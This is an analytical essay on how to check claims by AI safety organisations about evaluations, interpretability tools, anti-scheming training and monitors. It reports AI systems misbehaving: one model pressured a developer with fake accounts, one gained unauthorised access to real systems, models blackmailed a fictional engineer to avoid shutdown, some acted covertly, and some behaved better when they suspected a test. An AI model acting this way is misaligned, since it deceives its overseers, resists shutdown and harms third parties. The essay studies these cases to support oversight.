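Karnofsky's first goal was to make developers work urgently on safeguards, because falling short of a published standard would embarrass them. He considers this a partial success. He thinks Anthropic became better at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, than it would have been without the policy. Researchers prioritized classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and many other departments had to cooperate. Engineers had to run the classifiers cheaply in real products, other staff had to handle false alarms and requests for exemptions, and partner companies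 had to apply the same rules. Busy people did this work because the target was public and the leadership supported it. Karnofsky is still unsure that the result justified all the effort.

He calls the results on security mixed. The policy pushed Anthropic to build up its security work, but it also focused attention on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), perhaps at the expense of duller, broader improvements.

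Karnofsky thinks the policy did harm at ASL-4 and above. The safeguards it required looked unachievable without a long pause, so staff had no realistic target to work toward. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold could have badly damaged the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments. But any developer would face this problem, because the more a bad result would hurt the company, the stronger its motive not to find one. This is a good argument for having outsiders do the testing, provided they don't share that motive.

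The second goal was to try out practices that regulation could later require. Several laws now require developers to have a policy of this kind, but Karnofsky sees nothing close to a law that demands specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. He thinks this is because lawmakers care a great deal about what is feasible without slowing the industry, so they find it easier to require what developers already do.

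The third goal was to build agreement about AI's risks and how to reduce them. Karnofsky sees some success, because developers have acknowledged greater risks and spent more on safeguards as test scores rose, and Anthropic has published more about its risk assessments. Anthropic was less positive in its own announcement. It had hoped that reaching a capability threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it reports that this mostly did not happen.

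Biological risk was the clearest example. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

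Karnofsky says a large voluntary pause was never a core goal. Many people thought it was, and he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving that impression. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports people working on AI safety, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published on February 24, 2026, dropped the idea that the company would delay development or release for as long as its safeguards fell short. The policy still maps capabilities to safeguards, but as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic separately lists what it plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals on which it will publicly grade itself, and a Risk Report every three to six months.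 The reports explain how capabilities, threats and safeguards fit together, and in some circumstances the policy requires outside experts to review them.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: its tests were too ambiguous for it to make a public case for action, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. It cited a RAND report's judgment that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. Karnofsky added that some competitors would treat a unilateral pause as an opportunity.

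The change was still controversial months later. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed the change among reasons to question the company's commitment to safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary flexibility.

The new policy gives outside evaluators a regular document to examine, and Anthropic's staff have less reason to argue that a model falls just below a threshold. The large drawback for evaluators is that a bad finding no longer commits the company to a delay. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, it has to explain its reasoning in a Risk Report and describe how its safeguards compare with competitors'. The consequence is mainly public criticism, so whether an evaluation changes a decision now depends on how much the company minds that criticism.

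### Whether the plan failed

Habryka thinks the plan to tie conditional promises to evaluations failed. He says that around 2023, people worried about AI had to choose between urging governments to slow it down directly and asking for conditional promises, which skeptics could accept more easily. Most chose conditional promises. Evaluations were supposed to show when the conditions had been met, and company policies or laws were supposed to set out what would happen then. Habryka argues that no evaluation provides a clear trigger, no country has adopted one, and the few companies that tried regretted it. He would rather campaign to make developers liable for harm or to halt data center construction, and tell policymakers plainly that AI could cause human extinction.

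One reply was that people were working on evaluations before anyone proposed if-then commitments, and that evaluations are useful without them. Barnes's account of METR supports this, since none of the three benefits in it requires a developer to have promised anything. Another reply was that the real problem was a lack of political will. On this view, support for slowing AI had fallen well short of what the policies' backers hoped, but calls for an immediate slowdown had done even worse. Habryka disagreed, pointing to a California bill that would have made developers liable for some harms and to members of Congress who wanted a moratorium on data centers. He had seen no workable proposal for an if-then law.

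Habryka's claim that no company signed on is too strong. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, as its policy required, even though it was unsure that its models had become dangerous enough to need them. His claim is more accurate for the commitment with the highest stakes, which Anthropic removed before any model forced it to choose between stopping and breaking its word.

The lack of political will explains the disappointing results, but it does not show that the plan was sound. Karnofsky had always expected the policies to work largely through regulation, so the plan assumed that governments would eventually want to regulate. In Mayne's terms, this assumption was at risk from the beginning. No one knows whether a direct campaign in 2023 would have achieved more.

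### Models that suspect a test

An evaluation is useful to a developer only if the model behaves roughly the same way in the test as it will in use. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models. In 96% of cases, the model considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

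A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested, dismiss it and carry on as before, or it can behave well for the same reasons whether or not it is being tested. The figure therefore does not mean that the model was pretending to be good in 96% of cases. To find out whether the suspicion matters, testers need to change how strongly the model suspects a test and see whether its behavior changes too. Until they do, good results from such an evaluation are weak evidence that a model is safe to release.

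XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in an earlier test by the institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic and the institute both found it the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. They disagreed over whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models' awareness that they were being evaluated. Better training would give an AI developer good reason to go ahead with a release, but if the models behaved better because they knew they were being evaluated, the tests have become less informative and the danger may be unchanged.

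Models can also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for an exercise, which may lead them to do things they would otherwise avoid. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's evaluation partner had built the tests as simulations, and Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

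Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. The usual fallback is to monitor the model in use, typically by having another AI review its actions and written reasoning. But AISI found that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening too.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the difficulty is more general. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and developers may have trained their models to do well on the alignment tests they report. Cotra, who works at METR but gives a personal view in the essay, thinks it is premature to talk of auditors "verifying" developers' safety claims while those claims are too vague to check. Evaluators can still report what they saw and how sure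 they are, but they cannot certify a model as safe the way an engineer certifies a bridge.

### What evaluators can see and publish

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report show what an outsider can contribute despite these limits. In the report's misalignment section, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. It based this on several claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm.

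In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the section's conclusion but not with much of its reasoning. Their best guess was that the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

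METR's reason for agreeing is the most useful part of its assessment. If the risk is low because models have weak capabilities, that conclusion will stop holding as models improve, and the developer needs better safeguards before then.

METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after receiving its comments.

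METR had far more access for a second assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but it could publish less of what it learned. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence, but outsiders have to take much of its reasoning on trust. This is a serious loss because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

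In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold itself and, according to the same Risk Report, had updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report.

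Both reviews also came out more than three months after mid-July. By then METR had published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic may have heard the findings before the public did, but anyone claiming that a review informs decisions should give the date the developer received it.

### Independence and embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving such access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs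 indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

The main argument for embedding evaluators in a developer is that they can ask for the underlying data, while a written safety case contains only what the developer's staff chose to include. Even preparing data for an outsider can reveal incidents the developer missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its security tests and found three of the four incidents described above. It found the fourth in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The first search had missed that incident because it did not cover a set of tests with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

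Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority Anthropic couldn't revoke, and isn't independent in the sense required of accountants. An accountant would normally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees.

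METR is better protected from financial pressure. It accepts no payment from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees, although the companies give it substantial free use of their models. These rules address Apollo's worry about auditors with only a few large customers, but not the influence of friendships or the risk of losing access.

METR has publicly criticized Anthropic. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." A finding that a model was too dangerous to keep using would be a harder test. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low in its first review in 2025 and in both reviews of the August 2026 report, so these reviews are little evidence of how either organization would behave if they disagreed about that. Gyges is right that the comparison with banks fails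 here, because a bank supervisor has a government's legal powers and METR has only its reputation.

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about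 safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell from these statements whose account is right. Even if OpenAI's account is right, employees elsewhere in the company may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. A claim that relies on inside access is stronger if the developer has put in writing what its staff may share and with whom, so that nobody has to guess which disclosures count as misconduct.

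### Has an outside result changed a release?

Few cases are documented, and the best known is ambiguous. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4, published with the model in May 2025, that Apollo had tested an early version, found that it often schemed and deceived, and advised against deploying it. Anthropic released a later version and attributed Apollo's findings largely to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which the company had not yet corrected. Anthropic's own testers had also noticed this readiness, so the company would probably have changed the model without Apollo's advice.

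Outside reviews have had clearer effects on documents and procedures. In 2025 METR recommended changes to OpenAI's risk experiments on its open model gpt-oss, and later published details of how OpenAI had followed up. Anthropic revised its first sabotage report while METR was reviewing it (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR also reviewed the February 11 and March 3 versions of a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to resemble the March version (METR, 2026). Correcting the argument for a model's safety doesn't change the model, though a clearer report may improve a later decision.

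Tests of safeguards may have more practical value. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. METR says both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Fixing a vulnerability costs a developer much less than delaying a product, so developers are probably more likely to act on these findings than on others from outside evaluators. A repeat test could show whether the fixes worked.

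Incidents seem to have been the main reason developers have slowed down. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after models repeatedly misbehaved. Amodei counts delaying Mythos among the costly things Anthropic has done for safety. A delay supports this route only if an outside finding helped cause it.

The decision to release a model may not be the best one to influence. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before the public has access to them, because developers use them internally first. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. In a June 2026 progress report, METR told donors that periodically assessing a whole company looked more promising than assessing each release.

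Holding reviews every few months instead of before each launch makes sense if the greatest danger comes from models inside the company, and it removes the rush to finish before a release. But it is harder to check whether these reviews inform the company's decisions. A later observer can ask whether a release date moved, while a periodic review might influence security budgets, monitoring or the next training run without leaving any public trace.

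### Questions to put to a claim

1. Which decision should the finding affect, who makes it, and when? A specific answer would be "giving the safety team results two weeks before it approves internal use".

2. What result would lead the developer to delay, restrict or change the model, and did it say so before the test?

3. Did the model suspect a test, and did the suspicion change its behavior? A score alone can't answer this.

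4. What did the evaluators see, and what did the developer withhold? They should at least be free to disclose that something important is missing.

5. Who can block publication or end the evaluators' access? It helps to know whether they have published an unwelcome conclusion about the same company before, and whether they kept their access afterward.

6. Does a reassuring conclusion depend on the model being too weak to do serious harm? If so, the evaluators should specify what new capability would make it out of date.

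7. What did the developer do differently afterward, and would its own staff have found the same problem? The most convincing evidence is a dated record of the finding and the response, which both the evaluator and the developer confirm.

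## Checking claims to build methods and tools that developers adopt

Organizations on this route develop something for AI companies to use, such as a training method, a test suite, a monitor or a technique for looking inside a model. The benefit can come from routine use. A monitor that catches a few bad actions each week is useful even if no executive ever delays a release because of it. But the company has to keep running the monitor, pay for it, and keep it working with each new model.

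### Four levels of adoption

"Developers use our method" can describe anything from a footnote to a standard part of training. Strategy documents often blur four levels of use.

| Level | What the developer has done | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Mentioned the work in a paper or safety report | The passage itself, and what the developer concludes from it |
| Tried | Run the method in an experiment or a pilot | A joint paper or a dated account of the pilot |
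| Used in one model's testing | Relied on the method to assess a particular model | A description in that model's system card |
| Used routinely | Made the method a standard part of training, testing or monitoring | Statements that cover several models in a row |

A developer has adopted a method only if it uses the method routinely. Citations are the easiest evidence to collect but the least informative, because a developer may cite a method while explaining why it chose another, and a method can enter routine use without being cited. Pilots are more easily mistaken for adoption. An organization that "has worked with leading AI companies" may have run one experiment that nobody repeated, and the company may have had good reasons to stop there.

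### Early hopes for interpretability

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is a good test of this route because researchers have argued publicly for years about how it would reduce AI risk. In 2022 Neel Nanda, who then worked at Anthropic, listed 19 arguments he had heard for why it might reduce existential risk. He wrote the list in one to three hours and described the ideas as scattered and early. A small discussion group then rated the arguments, ranking speeding up other alignment research first, followed by checking models for deception and auditing finished models.

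Auditing was the most controversial of these. Nanda liked it but was wary of using interpretability during training, because a model trained to satisfy a tool might learn to fool it. Others preferred to use the tools in training, where they might steer a model away from deception before it became good at deceiving. One of them, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, doubted that audits would change much. He argued that if an audit finds a model safe, the developer could have skipped it, and if it finds the model dangerous, the developer holds it back and a competitor releases something just as bad. A year later Shah wrote that this argument undersold auditing, since competitors may feel less need to race against a company they know audits its models deeply.

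Auditing a finished model is part of a different route, informing developers' decisions, so only the tool used during training belongs here. Its task is harder than auditing because it must stay accurate while the model adapts to it.

In 2023 the researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published a critique of the list, mainly objecting that anything people want to do with interpretability can probably be done better without it. If Google DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a language model, Segerie argued, it would far more likely have found it through ordinary prompting. Researchers had mostly used interpretability to explain behavior that someone had already noticed. On adoption, Segerie wrote that GradCAM, a technique that highlights the parts of an image that influenced a model's answer, produced attractive pictures, but that Segerie had never seen anybody use it in industry.

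Technical results at the time gave some support to this pessimism. One study traced how GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by today's standards, chooses the right one of two names to complete a sentence. Segerie estimated that understanding the full analysis would take a three-hour video. The analysis covered only a single word and didn't explain why the model was considering those two names.

Nanda replied that he stood by his basic point that interpretability could help in many ways. He largely agreed with the answers Shah and another researcher, Richard Ngo, had already given Segerie. He kept changing his mind about whether researchers should think much about theories of impact day to day, or just do good science and pursue easy wins. Either way, he thought it was better to have several theories in mind than to plan backward from a single fragile one.

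### The turn to practical problems

By late 2025 Nanda was leading a change of direction at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The team would work directly on problems that matter for safety and where it had an advantage over other teams, and would measure its progress through experiments. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he no longer saw a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

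The new approach addressed one of Segerie's complaints, because a team that starts with a safety problem soon finds out whether a simpler method would solve it. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it suspects a test. Anthropic's researchers used activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a running model to strengthen or weaken a concept, and this simple technique worked better than complex ones. The technique was clearly used in testing one model, and it gives evaluators a way to vary how strongly a model suspects a test.

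Statements of the new strategy can still omit who will use the tools. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent staff worked in this area. It summarizes their theory of change as rapidly developing monitoring and control tools with "immediate, measurable impact" on safety problems. A monitoring tool has no impact until someone runs it, and the summary doesn't identify who would.

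Some researchers think the field gave up too much. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers now put in the extra effort of working inside a model, yet judge their results against easier methods that don't require it. Work then survives only if it beats those methods, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* claimed that nobody could have identified a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs, such as Newton's or Darwin's. This is a reasonable defense of basic research, but it belongs to the theoretical route. A group that relies on it shouldn't also tell donors that developers will soon use its results.

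Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has recently defended the original ambition in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that much of the field misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If so, useful tools should become easier to build, although developers would still need a reason to run them.

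By the end of 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted toward work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team did so partly because reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading outputs and reasoning is therefore becoming less effective, which weakens Segerie's objection, because it assumed that an easier alternative to interpretability would usually be enough.

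Incidents have increased demand too. Lindsey's team has put significant effort into investigating cases where Claude attacked real computer systems. The main question was often what the model had been "thinking" when it acted. This repeated use on real problems goes well beyond what Segerie could find in 2023. Routine monitoring of models from the inside appears less advanced. Lindsey describes improving and deploying it as increasingly urgent, which suggests that much work remains.

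The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while staff tried to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. In November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Goodfire became one of four outside groups assessing OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. OpenAI is seriously interested in Goodfire's methods and is at least trying them, but the work is too recent to count as routine use. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, it might have adopted the methods faster, but competitors might have lost access to them.

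### Three methods from release to use

Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect, an open-source framework for running tests on AI models, in May 2024. Two other evaluators, Apollo and METR, later moved their own testing to it. Their adoption makes tests easier to share and repeat, so it may help developers indirectly. Showing that developers themselves use Inspect would require a system card or technical report in which a company says it ran its safety tests in Inspect. Even that would not establish that Inspect reduces risk, because the developer still chooses which tests to run and what to do about a bad score.

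Developers also release testing tools. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists Bloom, an open-source tool for automated tests of behavior, in December 2025, and an improved version of Petri, a similar auditing tool, a month later. The Petri update added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make tests more realistic. Such release notes show that a tool exists and that someone maintains it, but not that another company uses it.

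Anti-scheming training went further, with a developer testing it on its own models. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo reported training two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider a written set of rules against deception before acting. In tests, the rate of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. However, the trained models mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this suspicion itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

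This was a strong result for Apollo, since few outside groups get to help train a frontier developer's models. It belongs at the second level because a joint experiment shows that OpenAI tried the method. To claim routine use, Apollo would need a later statement from OpenAI that it trains its commercial models this way.

The best-documented case of routine use began inside a developer. In 2025 Anthropic found that Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the training methods Anthropic developed in response and reports that the company has applied them to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Because the paper names the models, outsiders can look for later changes in behavior. But Anthropic was adopting its own employees' methods, so an outside group can't assume that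 its methods would move from experiment to production as easily.

### Apollo's move into business

Charging for a tool is one way to find out whether anyone values it. On January 20, 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It expected demand for its research and evaluations to grow beyond what a nonprofit could easily serve. It also set up a separate team to build products, starting with tools to monitor and control AI coding agents. In its first round of investment, led by the venture firm 50Y, investors offered more money than it wanted to accept.

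The nonprofit Luthien made the same change for more immediate reasons. It had joined a startup program that required a for-profit structure, and it complained that grants moved more slowly than the market it was trying to shape. Coding agents were spreading quickly, and Luthien wanted to release products before companies settled on how to supervise the agents.

Payment is better evidence of a tool's usefulness than praise. A company that renews a contract has decided that the tool is worth its price and the trouble of running it, which a research paper leaves open. Paying users also report faults. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes research and product teams that develop monitors together and use customer feedback to improve them. Revenue from customers also pays for maintenance, which grant-funded tools often lack after the grant ends.

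But it also matters who the customers are. Apollo Research says that its monitor, Watcher, checks trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) a month for growing companies that build agents and for multinational enterprises. That is substantial use, but most of these customers don't train the most capable models. Watcher could protect them from careless or badly behaved agents without changing how any of those models are trained.

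Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* also mentions pilots in which Apollo looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own monitors. Apollo and OpenAI are working to fix the vulnerabilities Apollo found. This work is useful, but it doesn't show that the two developers have adopted Watcher, which a reader could easily think because the page mentions all three names.

Most customers will pay to stop today's agents from leaking passwords or exceeding their instructions, but they have less reason to pay for protection against a future model that deliberately undermines its overseers. Apollo's monitoring team works on both problems, and says it chooses ones whose solutions should carry over to more capable systems. If sales depended almost entirely on the first problem, it would be hard to keep enough staff on the second.

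Apollo also evaluates models from companies it might want as customers or partners. It warned about this kind of conflict in its 2023 statement, and it is now one of the four groups inside OpenAI. OpenAI's rules for these assessments include disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. Apollo's commercial interests could make its reports too lenient, but they could also lead it to exaggerate, since an alarming report about coding agents might help it sell a monitor for them.

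Apollo has tried to protect its purpose by reserving the third and sixth seats on its board for independent "mission directors", who are allowed to put the mission first. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement. Mission directors would hold a third of the seats at that size or if the board expanded to six, so the other directors could outvote them on a simple majority vote. Philanthropy will continue to pay for Apollo's governance work and some of its research, which makes that work less dependent on sales.

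Apollo also paid its old nonprofit for the intellectual property it took over, at a price set by an outside valuation firm. This matters to donors because they had funded research for the public good, and a company with investors now owns some of the results.

### Cost, performance and support inside the company

Most claims on this route describe what a method does but leave out how much work a developer would have to do to use it. Engineers have to fit it into training or monitoring systems that the company is constantly changing. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity has to run alongside the model, and someone has to recheck it whenever the developer replaces the model. Outside groups may not be able to build such a tool for a closed model, because they can't see its internal activity. Methods that only add training data are much easier to adopt. The most efficient dataset that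 Kutasov and colleagues tested contained just 3 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what a company already trains on.

The method also mustn't make the model noticeably worse at its job, or developers under competitive pressure will be tempted to drop it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers some encouraging evidence. In the study, AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised fixes for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each agent trained a model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and tried to improve several safety scores at once. The best fixes significantly reduced the problems while "largely preserving" general capability. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

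If AI agents can produce fixes with so few resources, outside groups will find it harder to justify building more fixes for problems that already have good tests. They are more likely to have an advantage on problems that nobody yet knows how to measure.

Goodfire has also tested targeted fixes for unwanted behavior. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models and training data, reports that Goodfire traced such behavior to individual training examples and corrected it without losing the broader benefits of the training. Outside groups can do this with open models like Ai2's without anyone's permission. Such models are a good place to show that a method works, but a developer with a larger, secret training process would have to repeat the test.

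Someone inside the company usually has to want the method enough to find computing time for it, persuade the team that runs training, and defend it when it causes a delay. Joint research is one way for outsiders to find such a person, because coauthors inside a developer understand the work and have a stake in it. Redwood Research, for example, has worked with developers for years, and *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* recounts the findings of a paper that Redwood released with Anthropic in December 2024. If the only supporter changes jobs, however, the company may stop using the method without deciding that it failed. An organization can reduce this risk by getting a team, not just one researcher, to take responsibility for maintenance.

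These claims are difficult to check because developers rarely publish a full account of how they train and monitor their models, and may not want competitors or attackers to know which tools they use. Anthropic was using the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* months before it described them in May 2026, and during that time an outsider would have found very little public evidence of adoption. A lack of public evidence is therefore a weak reason to conclude that a developer ignored a method, but it is no reason to assume that the developer adopted it. A funder could ask the developer to confirm privately which of the four levels applies, to which models, and since when, which the developer could do without revealing how the method works.

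### Methods that work only on familiar cases

A developer can use a method on every model and still get little safety from it, if the method only fixes the cases its inventors had in mind. Kutasov and colleagues tested for this problem with two Claude models that had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models couldn't have read about it. They gave the models different kinds of additional training and measured how often they misbehaved in fictional situations designed to tempt them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

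Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptation in similar situations lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

The researchers then tried examples that looked quite different from the tests. In these examples, a person asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the AI answers thoughtfully, without being tempted itself or taking any action. This training matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. The results depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its character, the misbehavior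 rate was 19%.

They also trained models on documents about those principles and on stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the improvements survived further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This check matters because developers usually train a model in several stages, and a later stage could undo an earlier fix.

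A good test score can mislead. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations similar to the tests, and its blackmail rate in those tests was close to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. An organization that offers a developer both a test and a training method should therefore make the test situations very different from the training situations, or a good score may only reflect training on similar situations.

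The study mainly tested small and medium-sized models, and it doesn't fully explain why some of the methods work. Its results don't rule out harmful behavior in untested situations, and other companies might get different results with different models.

In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Chen and colleagues found that their best fixes carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used, to longer simulated conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. But they acknowledge that they didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before relying on the fixes.

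New kinds of failure also keep appearing. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up the original blackmail study and reported four more problems in frontier models, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud. A developer could therefore eliminate blackmail completely and still have serious problems to find. These cases don't show that Anthropic's methods failed, since the study wasn't designed to test them.

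In December 2026 Lindsey gave a more pessimistic summary than *Teaching Claude Why* had, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This deserves considerable weight because it came from inside Anthropic seven months after the study, when the study's methods were already in use. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training fixed little beyond the test, while other training carried over surprisingly far. A claim that a new method will make future models safer is much stronger if someone other than the method's inventors has tested the method on unfamiliar cases, and if the benefit remained after the developer finished training the model.

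## Checking claims to give governments and the public warning evidence

Developers can ignore outsiders' test results and reject their methods, but a government can overrule developers. Some organizations therefore aim demonstrations, measurements and incident reports at officials and voters, hoping they will constrain developers. This takes longer than persuading a company, because a safety team that believes a test result can act on it within days, while a senator who believes it still has to get a bill passed and needs an agency to enforce it.

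### How organizations word the claim

Palisade Research, which runs demonstrations of AI systems misbehaving, offers to "inform policymakers and the public", but the phrase leaves out what either should do. METR's president, Chris Painter, similarly told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that it is critical that policymakers have "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

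In July 2026, METR proposed that AI companies log cases of their agents misbehaving and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, the investigation of the worst ones. Investigators would establish what the agents were trying to do and trace the behavior to the model's training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The proposal also covers how to share the findings. It would give governments better evidence, but it doesn't commit METR to a view of what governments should do with that evidence.

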